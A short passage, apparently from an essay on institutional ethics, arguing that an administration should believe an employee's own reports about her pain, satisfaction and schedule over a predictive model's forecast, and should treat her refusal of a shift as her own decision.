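The original forecast gives the administration no evidence that her back doesn't hurt and no explanation of why she would wrongly say it does, so the administration should believe her. For the same reasons, it should believe what she says about her satisfaction now. Her claim about the schedule is the safest to doubt, but the administration should settle it with a trial rather than rely on the predictor.

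The administration can accept what she says without doing what she wants. It can believe that her back hurts and still ask her to work the shift if a hospital ward would otherwise have no staff. It then has to defend the decision to her on those grounds, and can't make the decision easier by recording that she isn't in pain.

The predictor may well be right that she will give way and take the shift on her day of worship. The administration can use that estimate to decide how many substitutes to train. But if she refuses the shift, it should treat the forecast as mistaken and the refusal as her own decision.
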